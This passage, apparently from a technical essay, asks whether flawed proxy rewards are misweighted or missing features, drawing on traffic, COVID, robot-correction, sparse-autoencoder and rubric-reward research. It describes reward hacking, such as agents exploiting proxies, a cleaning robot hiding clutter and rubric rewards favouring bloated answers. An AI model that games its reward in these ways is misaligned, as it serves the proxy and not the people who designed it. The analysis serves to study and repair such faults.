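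The comparison with speed fails altogether when two lists have different spans. The cyclist has a speed relative to any train, but a true reward that penalizes injuries can't be written as weights on a list without them. An engineer with such a list has no true weights to compare with the proxy's, and no formula can convert a colleague's weights on a longer list into weights on the shorter one.

The choice of reference frame also doesn't affect what happens. The laws of mechanics have the same form in the frames of the track and the train, so a physicist will predict the same collision in either. Similarly, the choice of feature list has no effect when the optimizer receives only the total score. But some training methods use the list itself. Under Krasheninnikov and colleagues' rule, for example, the list determines which rewards the agent treats as possible. A label based on that list isn't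 an artifact of notation, because it describes a part of the system that can change what the agent does.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Researchers face a similar difficulty when they decide whether a fault lies in the reward or the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. It divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the reward may be reasonable but the environment lets the agent avoid the task, for example through a glitch. Designers usually repair the first kind by changing the reward and the second by fixing the environment. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's constraints together define the task.

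One illustration is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets. The designers could penalize this or lock those cabinets, and either change could stop the behaviour. Forbidding an action and attaching a very large penalty to it often lead to the same best policy. Designers can therefore attribute the same failure to a missing penalty in the reward or a missing lock in the environment.

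"Fuzzy" may not be the best word for this. The boundary between tall and short people is fuzzy because some people are in between, but the robot's fault isn't halfway between a bad reward and a bad environment. It is a fault in the reward if the designers treat the cabinets as fixed, and in the environment if they treat the reward as fixed. As with feature lists, the answer can be definite once they say what they are holding fixed.

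But the choice is often less arbitrary than the choice between the pair T and A and the pair S and D. A company that sells the robot can change the robot's reward but can't lock every customer's cabinets, so it should choose the description based on what it can change.

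## Whether some feature lists are privileged

The argument that the label is an artifact assumes that no feature list is the right one. Anyone who rejects that assumption has to offer a rule that leads everyone who follows it to the same list, except for the units and order of the features, which don't affect the label. If one engineer can follow the rule and choose T and A (delay and hard accelerations) while another chooses S = T + A and D = T − A, the rule doesn't make the label objective.

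### The designer's own list

Pan and colleagues define misweighting by whether two rewards capture the same desiderata, and the designer is the obvious person to ask. Suppose she measured delay and hard accelerations, and typed 0.5 as the penalty for a hard acceleration when she meant 1. "Misweighting" describes what she did, and anyone who read her notes could confirm it.

Suppose another city with the same true reward buys a ready-made index of driver discomfort, which happens to equal T + 0.5A, and uses minus that index as its proxy. This designer chose the wrong measure and never set a weight on accelerations. The two proxies give every plan the same score, so the same optimizer will do the same thing with either. If the designer's list decides the label, the label is an objective fact about how someone made the proxy. It may explain how the error arose, but it can't explain a difference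 in behavior, because the agents behave the same way.

Some designers never write a list of features. Developers of language models often train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer, and use its output as the reward. They can still list likely reasons for those preferences. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) sets out five dimensions in advance, each with five features, such as clarity and conciseness for style. A language model then infers which features led a person to prefer one answer.

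Such a list contains only the features its designers thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extracted features from the answers people had compared. In one dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. Few designers would have listed that feature, so if a reward model learned to penalize sustainability everywhere, their lists wouldn't help them classify the error.

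### The concepts of the person whose goals matter

Desiderata are things that somebody wants, so perhaps the right list contains the concepts of the person whose goals the agent should serve. Lang and Forré give a formal version of this idea. They assume that a person has a finite set of features and assigns each trajectory ξ a strength λᵢ(ξ) for each feature i. They call this map from trajectories to feature strengths the person's ontology. If rᵢ is how much the person likes feature i, the true return of a trajectory is

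G(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)r₁ + λ₂(ξ)r₂ + … + λₖ(ξ)rₖ.

In one of their examples, a child rates four stories, and a researcher who already knows the child's four features wants to work out the weights.

| | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

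Stories 2 and 4 together give a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict the child's rating of any other story.

But the ratings don't show that these are the child's features. A researcher could replace scariness and moral lessons with their sum and difference (scariness minus moral lessons). The weights would then be 0 on the sum and 1 on the difference, and the predicted ratings would be the same for every possible story. Lang and Forré acknowledge that many different ontologies can represent the same returns and feedback.

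They also work out when one feature list can replace another. A linear ontology translation is a fixed matrix that converts the feature strengths on one list into those on the other for every trajectory. For example, the matrix (1 1) adds delay T and accelerations A to give their total S. No matrix converts S back into T and A, because two plans can have the same total but different delays.

The translation must also fit what the person believes, since people judge what they think happened. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reads some code and misses a security vulnerability. The translation must turn the substitute list's version of the evaluator's belief into the mistaken belief the evaluator actually holds, that the code has no vulnerability.

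Lang and Forré prove that if such a translation exists, the first list can express every return and every pattern of feedback that the second can. If the person's weights could be anything, the converse also holds. For the returns alone, this is equivalent to the span of the first list containing the span of the second. To learn someone's goals, a researcher therefore doesn't need that person's own list. Any list with a large enough span can represent the goals, provided it also fits the person's beliefs and the feedback is rich enough to determine the returns.

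T and A translate perfectly into S and D and back, yet the two lists give different labels. To decide between the lists, a researcher would need evidence about how the person thinks, and could get some by asking. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a mushroom-foraging task in which people say which mushroom they prefer and which features mattered to their choice. Someone who mentions colour and shape may be implying that weight doesn't matter.

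Even with good answers, the label would depend on which resident the researcher asked. One resident may think of delay and rough driving as two nuisances, while another has a single concept of a bad trip, which is roughly S. For the first, the original traffic proxy has a wrong weight, and for the second it has the wrong feature. Each label could be an objective fact about the rewards and one resident's mind, but neither would hold for every resident.

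### Features that the agent can change separately

A third approach is to look at what the agent can do. Suppose every car in a city burns the same fuel, so that emissions are a fixed multiple of fuel use. Penalizing fuel use and penalizing emissions then rank all policies the same way, so it makes no difference which one the designer picks. The choice matters once some drivers switch to another fuel.

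Features that the agent can't influence matter even less. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) trains a network to separate features that actions affect, such as the agent's position in a maze, from those they hardly affect. If a traffic reward included rainfall as one term in a weighted sum, a wrong weight on it would change every policy's score by the same amount and leave the policies' ranking unchanged.

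Whether an agent can separate two features depends on the policies available to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulator that Pan and colleagues later used. When Kompella and colleagues held restrictions at one of five levels for a whole run, stricter levels led to fewer deaths and higher social and economic costs. A government that had to keep one level throughout could not reduce deaths without raising those costs. A government that can change the level from day to day has more policies to choose from.

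*Independently Controllable Features* (2017) turns this into a rule for finding features. It assumes that for each underlying factor there is a policy that changes only that factor. For example, an agent can often move one object while leaving the others in place. In *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018), Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues trained agents to find such factors by trying actions, without reward from the environment.

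The rule can choose between T and A and S and D, sometimes in favour of the list that looks contrived. Imagine that the city has only two measures available, with these effects:

| | Change in T | Change in A | Change in S | Change in D | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the speed limit | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Coordinate the traffic lights | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +1.5 |

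Each measure changes both T and A, but only one of S and D. No other list has this property, apart from those that change the units or order of S and D. A feature aT + bA is unaffected by the speed limit only if a = b, which makes it a multiple of S, and unaffected by the lights only if a = −b, which makes it a multiple of D. On this list the traffic proxy has a wrong-feature error, because it responds to D and the true reward does not. This description of the fault is useful because the proxy gives the agent a reason to raise the speed limit, which does the city no good.

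If the city instead had one measure that changed only delay and another that changed only accelerations, the same rule would select T and A, and the error would be a misweighting. Under this rule, the label depends on the two rewards and the effects of the measures, not on anyone's way of thinking, so the rule comes closest of the four candidates to making the label objective.

However, the rule works only if we consider the two measures separately. A city that does half of each reduces delay by 1 and leaves accelerations unchanged. If combinations count as policies, the city can change T alone, A alone, S alone or D alone, so both lists pass. More generally, an agent that can vary every feature on one list independently can do the same for any recoding of that list. So someone has to specify which actions are basic, and real actions rarely affect only one feature each. *Independently Controllable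 Features* acknowledges that its assumptions may seem strong, and compares them to the constraints researchers add to make a hard learning problem manageable.

### Natural properties and natural latents

Some features might be objectively privileged. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. If he is right, definitions would have to start from the natural properties, which would block Miller's and Goodman's reversals.

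Naturalness isn't much help in the traffic example. Defining either delay or hard acceleration in terms of mass and charge would take a very long definition, and S would be defined by joining the two with a plus sign. T is perhaps slightly more natural than S, but that is a weak reason to call one label correct.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a statistical criterion. A latent is a variable that people infer from observations instead of observing directly. It is natural if it accounts for the relationships between the observations and people could still infer it after losing any one of them. For example, the level of congestion on a road explains why ten speed sensors along it all show low speeds at the same time, and any nine sensors would be enough to estimate it. Wentworth and Lorell show that such conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that agents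 with different concepts can translate each other's latents.

In Pan and colleagues' example of an ontological error, congestion is the concept that both speed and commute time are supposed to capture. In ordinary traffic, congestion might well be a natural latent. But once an agent blocks the ramp, the highway sensors show fast traffic and a sensor on the ramp shows a standstill, so no single level of congestion accounts for both. Whether a concept is a natural latent depends on the pattern of observations, which the agent can change.

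A guarantee of translation also doesn't determine whether a reward is labeled misweighted or wrong-feature. The pair T and A carries exactly the same information as the pair S and D, so if one pair meets the conditions for a natural latent, the other does too.

### What data can and can't identify

Machine learning researchers use the term "disentanglement" for the hope that an algorithm could find the right features by itself. A representation is disentangled if each learned feature corresponds to one of the separate factors that produced the data.

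Suppose, for example, that T and A, in suitable units, vary independently and follow the same normal distribution. A plot of the data is then a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. S and D are also independent and normally distributed, so no amount of data would show which pair had produced the cloud.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of two or more independent factors, there are other sets that would produce the same data, in which every new factor depends on all the original ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, concludes that a representation that is disentangled for either the original set or a new one must be entangled for the other. Learning the factors from unlabelled data is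 therefore impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. In experiments, Locatello and colleagues also found that they could not identify the well-disentangled models without some supervision.

Suitable assumptions can make the factors identifiable. If T and A are independent and each varies evenly between two limits, the cloud is a square with sides parallel to the T and A axes. S and D are no longer independent, because S reaches its maximum only when T and A are both at their maximum, which leaves one possible value for D. A learner that assumes independent factors and considers only weighted sums will recover T and A, apart from their units and order.

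This stops working if the learner also considers nonlinear transformations. The learner could stretch each feature until it was normally distributed, rotate the resulting round distribution, and undo the stretching. The new features would again be independent and vary evenly, but each would mix T and A.

Another way to add information is through interaction, as in the experiments by Thomas and colleagues. A third way is to assume that only a few features are present at once. In each case, the list is right only if the assumption is right, and a learner can't check every assumption against the same data.

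*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes an older warning from the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained that investigators name the factors they extract and then treat them as real. Latent variables, he wrote, "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". He still thought they could be useful to a scientist who already had a theory and was willing to use them to represent its terms.

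### Whether separate runs find the same features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list. The method relies on the assumption that few features are present at once. If the larger network really contained such a list, two training runs that differed only in their random starting point should find the same one.

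Separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder often don't find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the features the model truly uses.

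Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The two studies used different models, list lengths and matching rules, so their percentages aren't comparable.

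These unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Few unstable features reappeared individually, but together they spanned a similar region of GPT-2's activity in each run. Some overlap was inevitable, because the region took up more than half of the available dimensions. But a classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one run did about as well in another, so the features weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this result as "basis ambiguity", meaning that the runs had found different feature lists with roughly the same span.

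More data helps, but it can't solve the problem alone. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched those of the reference run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the smallest runs reconstructed the language model's activity almost as well as the reference run. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the lists will converge as the data grow, but they have to assume that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features, which is in doubt when several lists have the same span.

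To study people's preferences, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between pairs of answers in seven datasets, with a separate list of 32 features for each dataset. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. On average, four features were active in each comparison, and these achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices. The features also had some connection with people's own concepts. A language model judged that 60% of people's written explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

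To check whether the features were reproducible, they ran the method twice on one dataset and report that features from one run generally had close counterparts in the other. They give five matched pairs but no overall match rate, and they matched features by comparing written descriptions, which is a looser test than comparing the features themselves. In one pair, the first run's feature was withholding practical guidance for wrongdoing in general, while the second run's was refusing advice on violence or murder. Two engineers, each using one of the two lists, could easily disagree about whether a reward model has a wrong weight or a missing feature.

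The researcher also chooses the length of the list. For one dataset, a list of 32 features included 24 distinct ones, while a list of 128 included 72. Movva and colleagues call this choice "a judgment call".

This matters more when the features become part of the reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores an engineer can trace to a few features, and *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small scoring network on features related to preferences. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model to find features related to safety. In a reward model built from such features, the list is part of the model and an engineer can adjust its weights, so "this weight is wrong" can be a fact about that model. It becomes a claim about people's preferences only if the same feature also appears in other runs.

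Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activity as a substitute for a person's ontology, and cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that a linear translation between the two may exist. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much if individual features change from run to run, as long as together they span a large enough space.

### The COVID proxy that ignores political cost

The four ways of choosing a list don't all classify the error in the COVID proxy from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* the same way. Pan and colleagues include political cost in the objective, so on their list political cost has a proxy weight of 0 and the error is a misweighting. If an official had written only the proxy, the official's list would lack political cost, and the true reward would be outside the span of that list.

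The residents' concepts don't settle which feature list to use either. According to Pan and colleagues, restrictions are politically damaging when people see no clear signs of infection. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a plain-language description of the goal in a pandemic simulation that fits this account. Under that description, the agent should avoid "unjustified tightening", meaning raising restrictions while infections are low. A resident who thinks of unjustified tightening as a single thing has a feature for it, and the proxy gives that feature a weight of 0.

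Another resident might consider only infections and tightening. No weights on these two features can penalize tightening only when there is no outbreak. A penalty on tightening also applies during an outbreak, when tightening is justified. To cancel the penalty during outbreaks, the reward would need a bonus for high infections, which the agent would then collect even without tightening. The true reward is therefore outside the span of this resident's features, although anyone who records infections and restrictions could calculate the missing feature without a new measurement.

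The causal approach at least shows that political cost isn't redundant. Because it is the only difference between the two rewards, it must account for the slight fall in true reward that Pan and colleagues saw when they increased testing. But the agent can act only by changing the restrictions, and tightening them affects infections, the economy and politics together. No basic action changes political cost alone, so the rule that worked for the speed limit and the traffic lights can't select a list here.

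Whether an algorithm would find political cost in data depends on what the data cover. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can't measure a preference about something that never differs between the options. If governments had tightened restrictions only when infections were high, records of their decisions would contain no unjustified tightening, and nothing in those records would lead an algorithm to learn it as a feature.

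## Whether the distinction helps to diagnose and repair a reward

An engineer who always works from the same feature list can use the label to tell whether any change of weights would fix the reward. In the traffic example, where the features are delay, T, and hard accelerations, A, she can repair the proxy −(T + 0.5A) in a minute by doubling the penalty on hard accelerations. If the true reward also penalizes injuries, it fails the span test, so no weights on T and A will reproduce it, and collecting the injury data may take months.

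### Detecting a missing feature

Usually nobody has written down the true reward, so engineers have to diagnose the fault from how people react to the agent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. A robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes it away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The arm's feature list doesn't include distance from people. Her push also brings the cup closer to the table, and distance from the table is on the list, so a standard learning method treats the missing feature as a wrong weight. It changes the weight on distance from the table, and the arm moves closer to the table.

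Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to prevent this by estimating a confidence value, β, together with the weights. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and assume that people tend to choose trajectories with a low cost:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ′))

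Here ξ is the trajectory a person demonstrates, Φ(ξ) is its feature totals, and θ is the list of weights. The sum covers every trajectory ξ′ the person could have chosen. When β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely. If there are only two trajectories, with costs of 1 and 2, and β is 3, the person picks the one with the lower cost 95% of the time.

For demonstrations, the method has four steps:

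1. Start with 19 possible sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and treat all 171 combinations as equally likely.
2. For each combination, use the formula to calculate how probable the demonstration was, with 1,500 sampled trajectories standing in for everything the person could have done.
3. Update the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule.
4. Find the most likely β for each set of weights. If it is below a threshold for every set, no weights on the list explain the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask for help.

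Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the method considers only weights whose squares add up to 1. Otherwise, values of β for different sets of weights couldn't be compared.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

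| What people tried to do | Feature on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence for every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence, for some demonstrations, that they cared about the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

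In the last case, the lowest-cost trajectory immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and then moves it along at that height. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so they seemed to be making mistakes even though the list contained the right feature.

When a person pushes the arm briefly instead of demonstrating the whole task, the method has to work faster. It compares the push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amounts:

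β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, so u is close to u* and β is large. Someone who pushes sideways and happens to lower the cup uses much more force than lowering it requires, so β is small. The robot then changes its weights only to the extent that it can explain the push.

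This formula gives the same confidence after any recoding of the features. Two pushes that change T and A by the same amounts also change S = T + A and D = T − A by the same amounts, so u* stays the same. But in practice, Bobu and colleagues calculated β for one feature at a time, because people often disturbed several features by accident. This version depends on how the features are listed, because the same push can be an efficient way to change S but an inefficient way to change T.

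In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The relevant feature was missing from the robot's list in half the tasks. In these, the robot learned significantly better weights when it estimated β than when it assumed that its features could explain every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour when it estimated β, but they didn't rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain doesn't learn what the person wanted to correct.

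### When one feature stands in for another

The robot that inferred a concern for the laptop made the mistake the method was supposed to prevent. From the new starting position, some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop, so a listed feature explained what they did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that adding features to the list makes this problem worse, because some weights are then more likely to roughly fit any one demonstration, and the method treats the missing feature as slight noise. They think only a large and varied set of demonstrations can solve this. Low confidence is also ambiguous, since it can mean that people don't choose as the formula assumes.

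Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true reward is −(T + A), but the engineers list only T and fit its weight to residents' scores for past plans. If A averages 0.5T in those plans, each extra minute of delay comes with an average of half an extra hard acceleration, so the scores fall by 1.5 points per minute and the fitted weight on T is −1.5.

Changing the weight on delay from −1.5 to −1 would make the reward worse, even though anyone who knew that residents lose only 1 point per minute of delay would say that the reward overweights it. Suppose residents also lose 1 point per dollar of tolls, and a typical plan saves 4 minutes and 2 hard accelerations for a $5 toll. The plan's true value is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. The fitted reward also gives 1.5 × 4 − 5 = 1, but with the weight changed to −1 it would give 4 − 5 = −1, so a good plan would be rejected.

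The fitted weight works only while delay and accelerations rise and fall together. If a new plan saves 2 minutes but adds 5 hard accelerations, the true reward falls by 3 points, while the fitted reward rises by 3.

A measure of confidence can't be used to detect this omission. If A was exactly 0.5T in every past plan, a weight of −1.5 on T reproduces all the scores perfectly, so confidence is highest in the case where the omission is hardest to detect. If A varied around 0.5T, the remaining errors would look like noise in the residents' judgement.

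A wrong weight can also look like a missing feature. Suppose the engineers list both T and A but have fixed the penalty on accelerations at 0.5 when it should be 1. Their reward then leaves out a penalty of 0.5A. If fuel use averages 2A, in suitable units, they can remove the error by adding fuel use with a weight of −0.25, and they may conclude that residents care about fuel. The mistake will show only when drivers switch to cars that use less fuel to accelerate just as hard.

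To tell the two faults apart, the engineers need data in which the features vary separately. They could try a plan that reduces delay without affecting accelerations. In plans like that, the fitted weight on T would be −1 instead of −1.5. A weight that changes from one set of plans to another is a sign that the list is missing a feature.

### How a penalty on the weights favours some lists

When several rewards fit the data equally well, a learning method needs a way to choose between them. Many methods use a penalty on the weights. An L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty is the sum of their squares.

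Suppose again that A was exactly 0.5T in every past plan, so that −(T + A) and −1.5T fit equally well, along with many other combinations. One engineer uses T and A. Another uses U = (T + A)/√2 and V = (T − A)/√2, which are S and D rescaled so that the recoding only rotates and reflects the axes. If each of them picks the perfectly fitting reward with the smallest penalty, they get these results:

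| Penalty | Reward chosen using T and A | Reward chosen using U and V |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | −1.5T | −(T + A) |
| L2 | −(1.2T + 0.6A) | −(1.2T + 0.6A) |

With the L1 penalty, the first engineer learns a reward that leaves out accelerations, while the second recovers the true reward from the same data. The L1 penalty favours rewards that use few of the listed features. On the first engineer's list, −1.5T has a penalty of 1.5 and the true reward has a penalty of 2. On the second engineer's list, the true reward is −√2U, with a penalty of 1.41, while −1.5T uses both features and has a penalty of 2.12. An L1 penalty therefore makes sense only if there is reason to think people care about just a few of the features on the list being used.

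The L2 penalty is the squared length of the weight vector, so rotating the axes doesn't change it, but changing the units does. If the first engineer counts accelerations in tens, the L2 penalty selects about −(1.496T + 0.007A), which almost ignores accelerations.

Splitting a feature changes the penalty as well. If an engineer replaces T with separate counts of highway delay and local delay, the reward −1.5T needs a weight of −1.5 on each, and both penalties double. A learning method will then tend to shrink the importance of delay. People, by contrast, tend to give an objective more total weight when a questionnaire lists its parts separately, which decision analysts call "splitting bias." A city that asks residents about "delay" may therefore get a different weight from one that asks about highway delay and local delay, even if the residents' preferences are the same.

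### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that has detected a missing feature still has to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for a "feature trace" when its confidence is low. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and gradually moves it away. Each state on the trace should express the feature more strongly than every later state, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in their experiments, provides 741 comparisons for training a small neural network to measure the feature. The robot adds the network's output to its list of features with a weight of 0, then updates the weights using the push it couldn't explain.

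The researchers compared building rewards from feature traces with training a neural network to learn the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one feature missing from the list, the feature-trace rewards were closer to the true reward, however much data the two methods received. Features taught by 12 people who were new to the method were nearly as accurate as those taught by experts. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The study doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves what the robot's list lacks, or whether they can teach something as abstract as comfort.

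Low confidence can also mean that a feature is on the list but no longer works. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned to avoid a laptop, which someone then moved. When a person pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop's new position, none of the learned features explains the push. The method shifts the robot's path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be, and checks whether any feature would have explained the push there. In a simulated example, the push reduced the total for the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the total for a vase feature at 0, so the robot moved the laptop feature to the new position. If no feature had explained the push, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one.

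Changing the weights can't fix the reward in either situation, so an engineer who knows only this can't tell whether to update an old feature or add a new one. Lourenço and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with two objects and two features.

More recent systems often use separate procedures for features and weights. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model names a feature that might be missing and writes code to measure it. The system then refits the weights, checks the new reward against demonstrations, and repeats if necessary. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that spoken or written corrections are better for specifying features, while demonstrations are better for learning how much each feature matters. A person can easily say "keep away from the laptop" but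 would find it hard to state the exact weight.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for listed features whose weights the demonstrations leave unclear. If people consistently care about a feature, its value should vary little across demonstrations, so a feature that varies widely may need more attention. Their robot describes such features in words and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a study with a real robot, this recovered the reward better than asking at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same kind of signal to choose which pairs of behaviours people are asked to compare. Neither signal can reveal an unlisted feature, because there is no value to check for variation.

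### Repairing a reward without a diagnosis

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair proxies without identifying which kind of error each proxy contains. Any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction, so they train a neural network to learn the correction. In the traffic example, the correction is −0.5A. An engineer who uses S and D would write the same function as −0.25S + 0.25D, and training the network does not require choosing between the two descriptions.

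Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts by training an agent on the proxy. A person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy and says which are better. The network learns a correction that fits these preferences, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

Many corrections would fit a small set of preferences, so the method adds two terms to the training objective. One keeps the correction close to 0 for pairs of trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly. The other applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and keeps the correction close to 0 on the better trajectory, so the network mostly lowers the score of the worse one. This suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour. Both terms fade over time in case the proxy has some other fault.

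Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the COVID, glucose and traffic simulators and on a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, with other ways of learning a correction, and with Laidlaw and colleagues' approach of penalizing departures from the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, it did much better than every alternative except in the traffic simulator, where it only matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative and outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

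The advantage was statistically significant at some stage in every environment except traffic. In the glucose simulator, training an agent on the repaired reward for longer than usual eventually made its behaviour worse, so the repair had not removed every fault. The preferences came from a program that used the true reward with some random errors, and real people might be less consistent. The three proxies from the COVID, glucose and traffic simulators all have errors that Pan and colleagues call ontological, so these tests can't show whether the method works equally well for misweighting.

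Still, the results seriously challenge the idea that designers need to diagnose an error before they can repair it. But designers do have to decide what to record, because the correction depends on the state, the action and the next state. If none of these contains information about injuries, the network can't learn to penalize them.

### Changing criteria or weights in a rubric

When developers train a language model on a rubric, each criterion is a feature with its own weight, so they face the choice between features and weights directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write and weight the criteria for each question, then sort them into essential points, important points, optional points and common pitfalls.

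In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% goes to criteria about what to avoid. A developer could treat this as a misweighting and increase the second share, but that won't help much if the relevant criteria are missing from the rubric. The paper points out that it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated than to list the facts it should include.

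Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested both kinds of repair. One comparison method added new criteria at each training step, and another added two general criteria, necessity and factual correctness. A third raised the weights of the existing criteria about what to avoid. Their own method, FORK, beat all three. It takes the harmonic mean of the usual rubric score and precision, which is the share of sentences in a response that are both necessary and correct. A response with a rubric score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5.

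On a set of medical questions, a judge preferred responses from a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward to those of the untrained model 10.6% of the time. For a model trained with FORK, the figure was 68.0%. FORK changes both what the reward measures and how it combines the measurements, so its success doesn't show which change mattered more.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the criteria fixed and changes only how they combine. In a weighted sum, a response that misses a critical criterion can make up for it by meeting several easy ones. The paper's alternative gives credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them. Weights on two separate criteria can't do this, because both weights would have to be 0 to give no credit for meeting either one alone, and then meeting both would get no credit either. So a rubric can have the right criteria and still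 need a change that reweighting them can't make.

*RuACT* (2026) provides the closest comparison between adding criteria and reweighting them. Its training method compares the scores of several responses to the same question. If every response meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion adds the same amount to all the scores and has no effect on the comparison, whatever its weight. This happened in 61% of cases when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions.

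One remedy is to divide a criterion that every response meets into finer ones that only some responses meet. The new criteria share the original criterion's weight, so that splitting it doesn't make it count for more. These are the average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks:

| Training method | Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 45.04 | 56.52 |
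| Reweighted criteria | 45.27 | 57.28 |
| Finer criteria | 46.98 | 57.34 |
| Finer criteria and extra teaching | 47.17 | 59.12 |

Finer criteria worked better than reweighting in the smaller model, but the two were practically tied in the larger one. The extra teaching addresses criteria that no response meets. When the researchers included such a criterion in the prompt, the share of responses that met it rose from 1% to 91%. The model could already meet the criterion but almost never did so unprompted, so it needed examples more than a different reward.

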